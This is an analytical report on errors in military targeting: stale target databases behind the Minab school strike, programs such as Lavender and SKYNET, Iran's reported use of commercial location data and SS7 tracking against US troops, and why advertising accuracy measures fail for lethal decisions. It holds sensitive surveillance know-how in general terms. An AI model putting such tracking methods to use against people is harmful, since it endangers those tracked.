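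### Why old records go wrong differently from scores

A program like Lavender scores people on recent behavior, and its operators can recalculate the scores whenever new data arrives, but an entry in a target database stays the same until somebody edits it, no matter how much the site changes.

If 1% of the sites on a list stopped being military each year (an invented figure), an entry checked a year ago would have a 1% chance of being wrong. The chance would be about 5% after five years and almost 10% after ten. Of 600 entries unchecked for ten years, about 57 would be wrong, and the list would not show which.

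Raising the threshold has no effect on a list without scores. The only remedy is to review the sites again, and it makes sense to start with the oldest entries. The software's warnings were reportedly meant to prompt this review.

The kind of commercial data used in the earlier cases might have helped here. A geofence around the school would probably have shown a few dozen phones arriving on weekday mornings and leaving soon afterward, as parents dropped off their children. PlanetRisk used similar evidence to clear the aid worker. But advertising data from a town like Minab may be sparse, and a map search would have been a quicker way to identify the school.

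American targeting staff had made a similar mistake without any modern software. In May 1999, during the Kosovo war, a US bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had proposed the target, believing the building housed a Yugoslav arms agency. Staff checked it against databases of places to avoid, but these still listed the embassy at an address it had left about three years before.

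### What the inquiries have found

President Trump said on March 7 that Iran had hit the school. A US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost at once that the site of the school had been hit. By March 11, newspapers were reporting that the military had made a preliminary finding that the United States was responsible. Human Rights Watch (2026) responded that relying on outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions, as the law of war requires attackers to do.

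Since then the Pentagon has promised a thorough inquiry but has published nothing. Investigators interviewed service members in the spring, and The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* repeats a CNN report that the military also delayed a separate review of the intelligence. In October the Pentagon planned to withhold the report until after the November elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026). The department still had not accepted responsibility when Thomas Massie's articles of impeachment against Pete Hegseth cited the school in November, though it had accepted responsibility for the Kabul strike within three weeks.

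The fullest official finding comes from the UN fact-finding mission on Iran, which said on September 17 that it had reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had struck the school and a sports facility, and that both attacks were war crimes (Geo News' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026)). The mission found that the missile hit the building it was aimed at, which rules out a stray shot at the base. It did not find that the people who aimed it knew there were children inside. Anzalone's *UN Report* (2026) says the mission concluded that the US "intentionally targeted a school building," which is true only in the sense that the building was the intended target. The crime the mission named was an indiscriminate attack, and it said the US had acted recklessly, aware of a substantial risk that the building was civilian. CNN's account of ignored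 warnings would support the finding of recklessness if the Pentagon's own report confirms it.

### Old decisions or new speed

In the first weeks after the strike, much of the coverage focused on whether Claude had chosen the school. Baker argues that this was the wrong question because language models had nothing to do with the targeting. He attributes the strike to human choices made over many years, in which some people failed to update a database and others built a system fast enough to make that failure lethal.

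The reporting supports him on the first point. Officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Former military officers and people familiar with the campaign told Semafor the same (Albergotti, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, 2026). Some of them may have wanted to protect a system they valued, but blaming their own colleagues makes their testimony more believable. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, compares Minab with the 2015 strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan, which killed at least 42 people and which the United States called a "tragic incident," and with the Kabul strike, which it called a "tragic mistake."

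Others accept that the record was old but ask why nobody caught it. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI can share the blame even if it did not produce the bad intelligence, because such systems amplify existing failures by changing the conditions in which officers and lawyers exercise judgment. Bloomberg reported in September that officials called the strike a "cascade of preventable failures." Trump had asked for an overwhelming assault, which shortened the time for compiling targets. The officials also mentioned cuts to the staff who work on protecting civilians and too much reliance on technology.

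The military said it hit 6,000 targets in the first two weeks. Maven's stated goal was 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. Baker calculates that this is one decision every 3.6 seconds, or one every 72 seconds for each member of a 20-person team. That is too little time to check a site's history in satellite images.

But the speed did not make checking impossible. Suppose comparing an entry with a recent image and a public map takes 15 minutes. (This figure is also invented, and a formal review takes longer.) Checking 6,000 entries would take 1,500 hours, or three ten-hour days for 50 analysts. Many of the entries were years old, and the US had spent weeks building up its forces in the region before it attacked. The argument about speed is therefore more convincing as an account of what commanders wanted. They had software that could turn a list into strikes within hours and were under pressure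 to use it, so every check looked like a delay.

Baker blames both the fast system and the neglected database, so the main disagreement is about what to fix. If the database is the main problem, more automation could help. According to The Decoder, some targeting experts hope that software will compare target lists with services such as Google Maps and send any discrepancies to a person. The Pentagon has since announced an AI agent program that goes in that direction. The Minab school had a public listing, so such a check would probably have caught it. A false alarm would take an analyst only a few minutes to resolve.

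If the main problem is that commanders would not wait, the same check would give them one more warning to ignore. A warning is also easy to dismiss if it appears on a large share of old entries, and nobody has reported how many other targets carried one. The CNN report is the best evidence on what the main problem was, and it suggests that commanders would not wait, but it relies on anonymous sources. The Pentagon's unpublished report could settle much of the question.

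### The guards of Tehran

On the morning of the Minab strike, an Israeli air strike in Tehran killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Two days later, the Financial Times reported that Israel had been able to access nearly all of the city's traffic cameras for years and had sent the encrypted images to servers in Israel. One camera near Khamenei's compound showed where his guards parked their own cars. Algorithms added details to a file on each guard: his address, his work hours, his route to work and whom he usually protected.

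This was pattern-of-life analysis, but the analysts already knew whom they were looking for. As in the safe-house and Putin cases, they used the people around a target to learn where he was. The cameras filmed every passing driver, but the analysts needed to recognize only the few who worked for Iran's leaders.

SKYNET searched for unknown couriers, whereas analysts here had to predict whether one known man, Khamenei, would be in one known compound at a certain hour. The odds of being right were far better from the start, and they could test their predictions against his public appearances. According to the newspaper, they also had independent evidence from a CIA human source. A mistake would have been of a different kind, with missiles hitting a building that Khamenei had left and killing the guards and staff whose cars had revealed its location.

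The story comes from unnamed people with reason to make Israeli intelligence look all-seeing, and no outsider has confirmed how much the cameras contributed. The Financial Times also described a use of the data that is closer to screening. To find decision makers it had not known about, whom it could then watch and kill, Israel applied social network analysis, the study of who is connected to whom, to billions of data points. The killing of Khamenei does not show whether the analysis picked the right people.

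## Commercial location data used against US troops in 2026

Adversaries reportedly used commercial location data against American troops during the Iran war. On April 14, 2026, U.S. Central Command (CENTCOM) told Congress it had received "multiple threat reports" about adversaries using such data "to target or surveil" its personnel. Ten years earlier, PlanetRisk had demonstrated Locomotive to Pentagon officials, showing them what this kind of data could do.

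### What Central Command confirmed

Senator Ron Wyden's office sent CENTCOM four written questions, including whether it had received any reports of adversaries using commercial location data to target US personnel. CENTCOM said it had, and that one of its teams had passed the warnings to the staff who protect troops in the region, along with assessments of what adversaries could do with the data.

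CENTCOM did not name a country, explain how anyone had obtained or used the data, or say whether any attack had depended on it. Its phrase "target or surveil" would be accurate even if every report described only surveillance. Threat reports can also be wrong, and some reports before the Kabul drone strike contradicted each other.

Senator Wyden, Representative Pat Harrigan, a Republican who served in the Army Special Forces, and 12 other members of Congress published CENTCOM's answer on May 28 with a letter to the Pentagon. In *Foreign Adversaries Are Using Commercial Location Data to Target U.S. Servicemembers*, Wyden's office called it the first confirmation that adversaries were using such data to target US troops in an active war zone. CENTCOM had confirmed only that it had received reports of this, though it took them seriously enough to circulate them. It had nothing to add when Stars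 and Stripes, a newspaper for the US armed forces, asked for more.

Sherman (2026), in *Iran War Shows Adversaries Can Exploit Big Data, Too*, considers Iran the most likely culprit because it was fighting the United States, with China or Russia as the alternatives. The inference from motive is sensible, but it does not rest on public evidence about who had the data. Stars and Stripes also reported that US troops had received messages, apparently from an Iran-linked hacker group, warning that they were under surveillance and could be hit by drones and missiles. Some arrived through WhatsApp, where the sender needs a phone number but not a location, so the messages are weak evidence that the hackers knew where anyone was.

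### Bought data and phone networks

Phones in this war could also be tracked without location data bought from a broker. In July, the Financial Times' *US military smartphones targeted through roaming and ad tech* (2026) described attempts to locate phones through the mobile networks. Phone companies exchange messages over an old signaling system called SS7, partly so that customers can use their phones abroad. Someone with access to the system can abuse it to request a particular phone's rough location.

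The research project Mobile Surveillance Monitor recorded a wave of such requests before the war and in its first days. Two security experts who reviewed the records thought they suggested a coordinated campaign. Gary Miller, a researcher at Citizen Lab, linked at least some of the requests to an Iranian mobile operator. The records show networks blocking these requests, so they are good evidence that someone tried to find the phones but weaker evidence that anyone succeeded.

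Tracking through phone networks calls for different defenses than tracking through brokers' records. A network request is aimed at one known phone, and the phone company can log it and refuse it. A broker's records cover whoever happened to be using certain apps. The buyer can search them later without contacting any phone or network, so the people in them have no way to notice.

The evidence that Iran used advertising data is thinner. An anonymous US official told the Financial Times that actors linked to Iran were believed to have abused commercial advertising databases to track phones in Iraqi Kurdistan. The newspaper also reported that Iran was suspected of using advertising software there to identify hotels where US government staff and contractors were staying. Both claims may come from the same person.

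Iran and militias it backs hit several hotels in Iraq, Bahrain and elsewhere in the Gulf, injuring some US contractors and personnel. But an attacker could have found some of these hotels without phone data. For example, a missile hit the Crowne Plaza in Manama, Bahrain, and a public spending database lists several Defense Department contracts with that hotel. Experts also mentioned human spotters, and hotel reviews and Facebook posts by some personnel, as possible sources.

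Another US official told the newspaper that any claim that data tracking played "a significant role in attacks" was inaccurate. Officials have a reason to play down a failure to protect troops, and the denial doesn't rule out a minor role. But nobody has publicly tied a particular attack to purchased data, including data bought by the United States.

### A cement factory and a free sample

The Pentagon had known of the danger for ten years. The unannounced base where PlanetRisk found American troops was the abandoned Lafarge cement factory in northern Syria. In 2016, PlanetRisk's analysts noticed phones there that had come from military facilities in the United States through countries such as Canada or Turkey, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by 9to5Mac. US special operations forces and their allies were reportedly using the factory as a staging area.

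That year a contractor showed this tracking to officials at Joint Special Operations Command, which later used the same kind of data in VISR, so the demonstration served as a sales pitch as well as a warning. In 2021 the Journal's reporters traced phones in the opposite direction, from the factory to Forts Bragg and Hood in the United States, according to Popular Science's *Smartphone location data still poses a real security risk for the military*. Pentagon officials told the Journal that they had adopted policies to protect their personnel.

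In 2024 Meineck and Dachwitz, journalists at the German news site netzpolitik.org, worked with the broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk on location records that a US data broker had given them as a free sample. The sample contained about 3 billion data points from 11 million devices. The journalists found 12,313 devices that appeared to have spent time at or near at least 11 military sites in Germany.

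According to CSIS's *The European Front in Commercial Data Exploitation*, the sites included Ramstein, an air base that supports some American drone operations, and Büchel, where the United States reportedly keeps nuclear weapons. The journalists could also follow phones off the bases. Four phones went from Ramstein to a brothel, a visit that a foreign intelligence service might use for blackmail.

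The 12,313 devices would include those of people who live beside a base or deliver to it, so the figure is not a count of soldiers. The journalists needed only a map to narrow the sample from 11 million devices to this group, about one in 900.

The trade continued after the publicity. Reporters later received new free samples, the latest from July 2025, that exposed staff of the European Union and NATO, according to heise online's *Espionage via Online Gray Market*.

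### Known places and unknown people

This sort of data works well for identifying troops on a military base because most phones there overnight belong to its personnel. It would do poorly in a search for militants hidden in a city, where hardly anyone belongs to an armed group.

Suppose an analyst has evidence with a likelihood ratio of 100. (The number is invented.) The same evidence leads to very different conclusions:

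| Share of the searched phones that belong to the group | Probability after the evidence |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% |
| 1 in 2 | 99% |
| 9 in 10 | 99.9% |

In the first row, the evidence turns odds of 1 to 9,999 into 100 to 9,999. In the third, it turns even odds into 100 to 1.

SKYNET's measured likelihood ratio was more than 60 times higher than this, yet most of the phones it flagged would have belonged to people who weren't couriers, unless Pakistan had thousands of them. A much cruder test would do better on a base, and in the last row the analyst is right nine times out of ten without any test. However, the starting share is that high because it already accounts for the overnight stay, so the analyst cannot count the stay again as new evidence.

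Outsiders did not have to work out who belonged on the base, because the armed force that runs it had already separated its own people from everyone else by fencing the site and deciding who may sleep there. An armed group hiding in a city tries to prevent its members from being separated from the people around them in this way.

Experts disagree about how much skill an adversary needs to use this data. "This isn't sophisticated," Clayton Swope, a senior fellow at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Experts*. He argued that anyone could buy advertising data and use AI tools to pick out people who live in military housing. Sherman thinks states with advanced intelligence services pose the greatest danger, because turning raw records into useful intelligence takes money, computing power and knowledge. The German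 journalists' work supports Swope when the base is already known. Sherman's argument is stronger when the location is unknown, because an analyst must then decide which of many unusual patterns are significant.

Commercial data can show whose phones are on a base without being important to an attack on it. Large bases are visible from space, and Sherman notes that a Chinese company was already using AI to catalog activity at American bases in the Middle East. Phone records would add more at places an armed force has tried to keep secret, such as the cement factory. Analysts recognized the phones there because they had come from American bases. Without that history, the analysts would have seen only a cluster of phones in a war zone.

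The high base rate also depends on the boundary being correct. Anyone who used the old boundary of the naval base in Minab in 2026 would have mistaken the phones of teachers and parents in the school for those of the Revolutionary Guard. Lists of known places, including those that feed Maven, have the same weakness.

### Who bears the errors

Soldiers on a base are combatants, but contractors, cooks and cleaners are normally civilians, so belonging to a base doesn't make someone a lawful target. Suppose 100 phones spend the night on a hypothetical base, 70 of them soldiers' phones, 20 contractors' and 10 local workers'. An analyst who marks all 100 owners as belonging to the base is right every time, but only 70% of them are combatants. The officers who checked Lavender's list may also have measured affiliation instead of combatant status if they counted any link to Hamas as correct.

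Whether a phone belongs to a soldier or a civilian matters less in an attack on the base itself, which is a military objective. The law lets an attacker strike the base even though civilians work there, unless the expected harm to them would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The distinction matters much more when an analyst tracks phones after they leave the base. A local cook who works the night shift leaves a location record much like a soldier's, and that record leads each morning to a house on a civilian street.

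Location data also exposes the families of US troops. According to CSIS, the journalists could use the German sample to track devices traveling to schools for the children of US personnel. A phone that stays in military housing overnight may belong to a soldier, a spouse or a teenager.

The United States moved some personnel from its bases into hotels to protect them. This probably made the troops harder to find, because most phones in a hotel, unlike those on a base, belong to civilians. But it also put hotel staff and other guests in danger from any Iranian strike on the troops.

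### What the Pentagon changed

CENTCOM had tightened its rules before the war with a policy of December 4, 2025, which directed personnel to turn off location features when they did not need them and set stricter limits as the threat level rose. On February 28, the first day of the war, the commander imposed the highest level across the region. However, CENTCOM did not ban personal smartphones, and it acknowledged that turning off location features does not always fully disable them.

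In April, CENTCOM told Senator Wyden's office that it had switched off personalized advertising on government phones, but that users could still edit a separate setting for ad-targeting information. The lawmakers took this to mean that the advertising ID was still active. CENTCOM expected to be able to disable location services completely by May 6, and Wyden's office said it gained that ability that month. The National Security Agency and the federal government's civilian cybersecurity agency had for years recommended disabling advertising IDs.

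Over the summer, the military services sent Wyden written confirmation that they now disable advertising IDs. Wyden and Harrigan (2026) published the replies on September 4. Satter (2026), in *US military turns off ad trackers on devices*, added dates from the Army.

| Service | Government phones | Windows computers |
|---|---|---|
| Army | Off by default since at least February 2026 | Off since before 2021 |
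| Navy and Marine Corps | Off, start date not given | Not stated |
| Air Force | iPhones off, start date not given; Android off since July 23–27, 2026 | Off since July 23–27, 2026 |
| Special Operations Command | Off, start date not given | Off "recently," as of July 28, 2026 |

The Army's date appears to conflict with CENTCOM's answer in April. The command may manage some phones separately, or the Army may have meant a default that users could change. Either way, at least some government devices lacked full protection in the first months of the war.

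Zach Edwards, a co-founder of the privacy company Decryptads, told Satter that disabling the ID would keep the devices out of many vendors' bulk sales but that people might still be tracked in more complicated ways.

Wyden and Harrigan wrote that data from military sites was still on sale and offered several explanations. The services might have disabled the IDs too late or incompletely, or brokers might be able to follow phones without them. They were particularly alarmed by a third possibility, that all the data now came from personal phones that troops and contractors brought to work. In that case, the new settings on government devices would not affect the data still on sale. They asked the Pentagon's inspector general to search the location data the department had already bought for records from its own bases, and to find out how much of it came from personal phones. Because the Pentagon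 buys this data itself, it can use such a search to test its defenses directly.

Eva Galperin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, also considers personal phones the bigger risk, according to *US military disables ad trackers amid concerns over troops' safety* (Slayton, 2026). She added that records from before the change could still be useful to an adversary, though not in real time. Old records would lose value fastest for tracking people who move around, and more slowly for locating bases and the houses near them, which stay in place even if different families live there.

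In late July, some troops in Jordan learned that they would have to give up their phones, two people told Reuters (*US troops may be ordered to surrender phones*, 2026). A third said that commanders were considering this for the whole region but had not decided. The main worry was the videos that troops posted. Admiral Cooper, CENTCOM's commander, wrote that Iran knew it had fired a weapon but not whether it had missed by 50 meters, and that it could find out simply by watching published footage. The videos thus helped Iran with assessment, the last step of the kill chain. Cooper warned that civilians in the Gulf countries under attack could die as a result.

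Confiscating those phones would also cut off their advertising data, which no setting can guarantee, but thousands of troops rely on their phones to reach their families.

Of these steps, only confiscation does much about tracking through phone networks. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Project Announcement* (2025) opened an audit of the Pentagon's wireless contracts at the request of Wyden and another senator. *Hegseth Accused of Exposing Troops to Enemy Spies* (Latchem and Neal, 2026) reports that the auditors found the department had not checked whether phone companies were adequately protecting data that could reveal troops' locations and contacts. The armed forces had more than 568,000 wireless lines in January.

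Sherman argues that weak privacy laws, including gaps that governments left open for national security reasons, can end up harming national security. Harrigan has proposed a narrower remedy, a law to stop technology companies from selling the digital traces of US government employees. To obey such a law, a broker would need to know which phones belong to government employees, and a list of those phones would be very useful to an adversary. Limiting the sale of everyone's location data would not require a list, but it would leave the Pentagon with less data to buy.

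## Whether advertising's measures of accuracy hold for lethal decisions

Consumer profiles are often wrong about facts as simple as a person's age or sex, but advertisers can still make money from them because each mistake costs very little. An armed force that judges its target lists as an advertiser would is using a standard from a business in which most predictions fail.

### How often purchased profiles are right

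Neumann, Tucker and Whitfield (2019), in *How Effective Is Third-Party Consumer Profiling And Audience Delivery?*, tested more than 90 ready-made audiences from 19 data brokers. In early 2016 they asked six ad-buying platforms to run a charity campaign in Australia aimed at men aged 25 to 54. The platforms combined brokers' data with software that chooses where ads appear. On average, 59% of the ads reached men in that age group, with a range of 40% to 72%. Neumann, Tucker and Whitfield then tested the brokers' labels separately from the software, by comparing them with what members of a survey panel had said about themselves.

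In *Is first- or third-party audience data more effective* (2023), Neumann, Tucker and colleagues looked for a rarer group, people who help choose the technology their employers buy. They surveyed 1,249 people from five purchased audiences and 600 random visitors to the same network of websites and apps.

| Audience | Share who belonged | Share expected by chance | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men aged 25–54, chosen by ad platforms | 59% | 26.5% | 2.2 |
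| Men aged 25–54, brokers' labels alone | 24.4% | 26.5% | 0.9 |
| Men, brokers' labels alone | 42.3% | 50% | 0.8 |
| People aged 25–34 | 25.7% | 18% | 1.4 |
| People interested in sports | 87.4% | 67% | 1.3 |
| People who choose technology at work (five audiences) | 9.4–18.2% | 16% | 0.6–1.1 |

The sports audience has the highest hit rate in the table, but only because most people are interested in sports. One of the worst results, 24.4%, may be slightly unfair to the brokers. For most of them, the researchers could check only whether users were men aged 25 to 44, who made up about 18% of internet users by the study's figures, so 24.4% may be a little better than chance.

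Newer tests of a different kind of label also found low accuracy. Truthset's *The Challenges of Using IP Address for Audience Identification and Measurement* (2025) examines how well six data providers match internet addresses to households. Advertisers use these matches to aim ads at television sets. Truthset compared the providers' records with those of two internet providers and a television distributor, which know where their customers live. The matches were right 13% of the time on average, and 18% of the time for the best provider. PPC Land's *IP-based CTV targeting fails 3 in 4 times, Adstra study finds* (2026) reports Truthset's accuracy figures for other labels, which were 61% for gender, 41% for the presence of children and 13% for age.

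Truthset sells data checking, so it benefits when buyers worry about accuracy. Two trade groups commissioned the household study. One of them, CIMM (2025), reports that television companies such as Comcast and DirecTV founded the other, which promotes more reliable ways of identifying households. These interests are a reason to treat the exact percentages with caution, but the academic audits also found poor results. Corpus and Koenecke (2026) note in *Into the Unknown* that advertising platforms do not publish estimates of their own accuracy.

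Some profiles are correct but attached to the wrong person. In 2023, Neumann and colleagues traced part of the inaccuracy to companies that linked one person's record to someone else's browser. In the 2019 tests, brokers were right about a user's sex 51% of the time in homes without children but 37% in homes with them, probably because families share devices. An Israeli officer said most of Lavender's errors occurred because militants had given their phones to sons and brothers.

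### Why advertisers profit anyway

An advertiser gains from showing someone an ad if the click it can expect is worth more than the ad costs:

chance of a click × value of a click > cost of the ad

Dividing both sides by the value of a click gives the lowest chance at which the ad is worth buying:

threshold = cost of the ad ÷ value of a click

If an ad costs 0.2 cents and a click is worth a dollar, the advertiser breaks even when 0.2% of people click. In a hypothetical example from Zuiderveen Borgesius, a person who visits more than ten furniture websites a week has a 0.4% chance of clicking on an ad for chairs, compared with 0.1% for a random user. Showing the ad to 1,000 people costs $2. It brings in four clicks worth $4 if they fit the furniture profile, and one click worth $1 if they are random users. The profile doubles the advertiser's money even though it is wrong about 996 of the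 1,000 people.

Whether the profile makes money depends as much on its cost as on how well it predicts. Neumann and colleagues estimated in 2019 that a thousand ordinary display ads cost $1.67 without targeting and $4.20 with it, mostly because of the price of the data and the extra companies involved. At 0.42 cents an ad, the threshold rises to 0.42%, and the furniture profile loses money. In their own campaign, targeting made ads 2.2 times as likely to reach the right men. That was worth the cost for video ads, which became 1.6 times as expensive, but not for display ads, which became 2.5 times as expensive.

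### The threshold for killing

A similar calculation gives a threshold for an attack, provided that someone puts weights on the two possible mistakes. Let *p* be the probability that a person is a fighter. An attack on him kills a civilian by mistake with probability 1 − *p*, and a decision to spare him misses a fighter with probability *p*. The attack does less expected harm if

(1 − *p*) × harm of a wrongful killing < *p* × harm of a missed fighter

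Solving for *p* gives

threshold = harm of a wrongful killing ÷ (harm of a wrongful killing + harm of a missed fighter)

If a wrongful killing is as bad as a missed fighter, the threshold is 50%. If it is ten times as bad, the threshold is about 91%, and if it is a hundred times as bad, 99%. Even the 50% threshold is 250 times the advertiser's 0.2%.

How to weigh false alarms against missed targets is a moral and military judgment that no data set contains. In *Would You Mind Being Watched by Machines?*, Müller (2009) observed that the tolerable error depends on the task. A bank would rather query a genuine card payment than miss a fraudulent one, while an email user would rather see some spam than lose a real message. Müller thought that searches for terrorists must start broadly to avoid missing anyone and then narrow, because if a program names 200,000 suspects, nearly all of them are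 innocent. That is sensible for a search, where a false alarm wastes an analyst's time, but when the next step is an attack, a false alarm can kill an innocent person.

The calculation above assumes that an army must attack now or lose the fighter, but often it can keep watching. Suppose continued surveillance would give the army another chance at him three times out of four. Holding fire then does, on average, a quarter of the harm of losing him for good, and the threshold at equal weights rises from 50% to 80%.

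The calculation also leaves out everyone else nearby. For strikes in Gaza on junior militants at home, one officer typically estimated that ten other people were in the house. With ten bystanders, the attack does more harm than good even if the army is certain of its target, unless missing him is more than ten times as bad as killing a civilian. Officers reported limits of 15 or 20 civilian deaths for a junior militant, which suggests that the army was prepared to treat missing him as 15 or 20 times as bad as killing a civilian. Taken literally, a weight of 15 would also justify attacking a man alone in a field on a 6% chance (1/16) that he was a militant, and almost any target list would be accurate enough.

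Under the law of war, a high value placed on killing fighters cannot make up for weak evidence that someone is a fighter. An attacker may weigh harm to bystanders against the military advantage only after concluding that the target is lawful.

### Two similar tests with opposite results

Lift does not show whether a list is above or below the threshold. The NSA's SKYNET program, which scored 55 million phones in Pakistan, and Lavender, which scored the people of Gaza, had similar false-positive rates. The table compares Lavender with the weaker version of SKYNET's random forest, assuming that Pakistan had 1,000 couriers and the armed groups in Gaza had 47,653 members, the number in the Israeli army's later database.

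| | SKYNET | Lavender |
|---|---|---|
| Searched | 55 million phones | 2.3 million people |
| Base rate | 1 in 55,000 | 1 in 48 |
| Recall | 50% | about 70% |
| False-positive rate | 0.18% | about 0.16% |
| Correctly flagged | 500 | 33,300 |
| Wrongly flagged | 99,000 | 3,700 |
| Precision | 0.5% | 90% |
| Lift | 276 | 43 |

SKYNET's lift is more than six times Lavender's, but it is wrong about 199 of every 200 people it flags, while Lavender is wrong about one in ten. Most of this difference in precision comes from how common targets are in each population. Lavender's error rates would give a precision of about 0.8% if applied to Pakistan's phones, and SKYNET's would give about 85% if applied to Gaza.

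The NSA measured SKYNET's false-positive rate, and the precision follows from the guess about the number of couriers. For Lavender, the officers reported the precision, and the false-positive rate follows from it. If the reported 90% precision is too high, Lavender's false-positive rate is higher than the table shows.

Lift misleads because precision equals the base rate multiplied by the lift. To reach a precision of 50%, a search for 1,000 couriers among 55 million phones needs a lift of 27,500, while a search of Gaza needs a lift of only 24. A perfect list in Gaza would have a lift of 48, the maximum possible there. An official who hears only that a program is 276 times better than chance cannot tell whether most of the people on its list are innocent.

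An advertiser can often ignore this problem because its base rate stays roughly the same from one campaign to the next. It knows how often random users click, so it can convert a lift of 4 directly into clicks and dollars. When an army moves a program from one war to another, the base rate changes by an unknown amount.

Even the precision of a whole list can mislead, because the rule for attacking applies to each person. The earlier model gave a 58% chance to a man who only just reached Lavender's threshold. That would pass a 50% threshold but fall far short of 91%.

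### The missing feedback

An advertiser knows within seconds whether someone clicked. It can also run a controlled trial by showing the ad to a random half of an audience and comparing what the two halves buy. To find out whom its profile misses, it can show some ads to people outside the profile and count their clicks.

Unlike advertisers, armed forces cannot run randomized trials of their lethal targeting, and they never learn what someone they killed would have done if he had lived. They also investigate few of the people whom a program did not flag, so they usually discover a missed fighter only if he attacks someone or another source names him.

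Advertisers did not learn from clicks and sales how poor their data was. Truthset explains that buyers judged data by campaign results and that sellers competed on size and price, which are easier to measure than accuracy. Few companies had verified records to check against, and buyers trusted vendors by default. This did limited harm to advertisers because they wanted sales rather than a correct list of men aged 25 to 54. The nearest military equivalent to counting sales is counting fighters killed, which requires knowing who the dead were.

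Often nobody knows whether the people killed in a strike were fighters. Just Security refers to records in which US officials classified the vast majority of people killed in drone strikes as "unknown". If an army counts such people as enemies unless someone proves otherwise, its recorded precision (the share of the dead it counts as enemies) can hide a large change in the true share of fighters. Suppose it kills 100 people, 60 of them fighters, and investigators identify a quarter of the 40 civilians. The army records ten mistakes and a precision of 90%. If only 40 of the next 100 dead are fighters, and investigators again identify a quarter of the civilians, the army records 15 mistakes and a precision of 85%. True precision has fallen from 60% to 40%, but recorded precision has fallen by only 5 points.

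| Fighters among 100 dead | Civilians identified | Recorded precision | True precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10 of 40 | 90% | 60% |
| 40 | 15 of 60 | 85% | 40% |

The recorded figure falls by five points while the true figure falls by twenty. A commander watching the recorded figure for signs of trouble might attribute such a small drop to chance.

Google's advertising system labels people whose sex it cannot infer as "unknown," and advertisers who select only men or only women leave them out. Corpus and Koenecke helped a US state agency redesign a campaign to reach them too, because people with few online records are more likely to be poor. Leaving someone's status unknown is a small step, but it keeps uncertain cases from being counted as successes.

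### Evasion and the demand for targets

Unlike people who read about chairs, fighters have strong reason to hide the signs that analysts look for. Once they know a sign, they can stop showing it, while their neighbors, who do not know it is suspicious, continue to show it.

In an invented example, a city of a million people has 1,000 fighters, and a rule based on phone use flags 500 of them and 1,000 other people. The rule's precision, the share of flagged people who are fighters, is 33%. The fighters then learn about the rule and change their habits, so it flags only 50 of them but the same 1,000 others. Precision drops to 5%, while the list shrinks only from 1,500 names to 1,050. A commander who does not know which people on the list are fighters could mistake the shorter list for progress against the group.

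Advertising data already has a mild version of this problem. In the 2023 study by Neumann and colleagues, the brokers knew less about people whose browsers block tracking. These people made up about half of the random visitors but only 7% to 28% of the purchased audiences. Most of them were probably not hiding from anyone in particular. Militants who give up their phones, as the suspects in the safe-house case did, disappear from such data more completely.

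War also changes how everyone else behaves. In Gaza, civilians fled their homes and replaced lost phones. Even in peacetime, consumer data goes out of date quickly. Truthset found that the accuracy of household matches varied from day to day, and that buying data on December 8 instead of December 7, 2024, could change who saw an ad. A test of a targeting program from before a war, or from the war's second week, may be a poor guide to the program's accuracy in the third month.

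The threshold can change with the number of people someone wants to select, even when the evidence does not. A Facebook advertiser chooses the size of an audience in advance, and the system fills it with the best matches available. An Israeli officer described something similar when he said that the army attacked at a lower threshold on days without targets.

An advertiser that sets its threshold for selecting people too low loses money, because the additional ads cost more than they earn, and the loss appears in its accounts. A commander who lowers the threshold gets more targets, and the harm falls on people he will never meet. If the army counts the dead as enemies, his records improve.

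### What the law means by doubt

Under the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, an attacker who doubts whether someone is a civilian must treat that person as one. Neither the United States nor Israel has ratified the protocol, and governments disagree about how much of the rule binds all states as customary law.

An earlier edition of the US Defense Department's *Law of War Manual*, which Just Security quotes, denied that the law presumes people are protected from attack. It said commanders had to decide in good faith on the information they had, and that a presumption might demand more certainty than war allows. In July 2023 the department revised the manual to tell commanders to presume that people are protected unless the available information indicates that they are lawful targets. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, takes a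 middle position because many states object to a strict reading. It asks for a careful assessment of whether there are sufficient indications to justify an attack. It adds that states have hardly addressed the question for wars against armed groups, which include the conflicts in Pakistan and Gaza.

None of these texts gives a number. Read literally, the rule would forbid an attack even at 99% certainty, since some doubt remains, and almost no army could fight under it. When Britain ratified the protocol, it declared that the rule applied only to substantial doubt that remained after an assessment of the information. A threshold of 50%, which treats the two possible mistakes as equally bad, would also be a strange reading, because a commander who thinks a man is as likely to be a civilian as a fighter is in doubt by any ordinary meaning of the word.

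Whether a probability from a computer can ever be enough for a lethal decision is a separate question. Just Security sees no reason to treat a program's output as different in kind from an informant's report or a soldier's observation, because those can be wrong too. On this view, what matters is how much weight people give each source and what else they check.

A puzzle from the theory of evidence suggests why a high probability may not be enough to justify a lethal decision. A thousand people watch a rodeo, but only 499 bought tickets. Each spectator is more likely than not to have sneaked in, yet few courts would make one pay on that basis alone, because the evidence would be the same for someone who held a ticket. A profiling score is better evidence because it depends partly on what the person did, but much of the probability behind a flag may still come from where the person lives.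 If 90% of the men in a district are fighters, a program that flagged every man there would be right 90% of the time without examining any of them.

The stronger legal objection is that programs often estimate the wrong thing. Just Security points out that civilians become targets by taking a direct part in the fighting, but metadata mostly reveals their associations, not their actions. If a program is 95% sure that a man belongs to an organization, and four out of five of its members are fighters, there is a 76% chance that he is a fighter. Even if the program's 95% figure is accurate, there is still considerable doubt about whether he is a fighter.

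The article also argues that civilians in a war zone can usually work out that carrying a rifle or driving with fighters is dangerous, and avoid it. They cannot do this when the danger lies in a combination of phone calls and trips that only a computer recognizes. Müller, writing about American surveillance in 2009, argued that a data-mining flag was not enough to justify even breaching someone's privacy.

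### People make mistakes too

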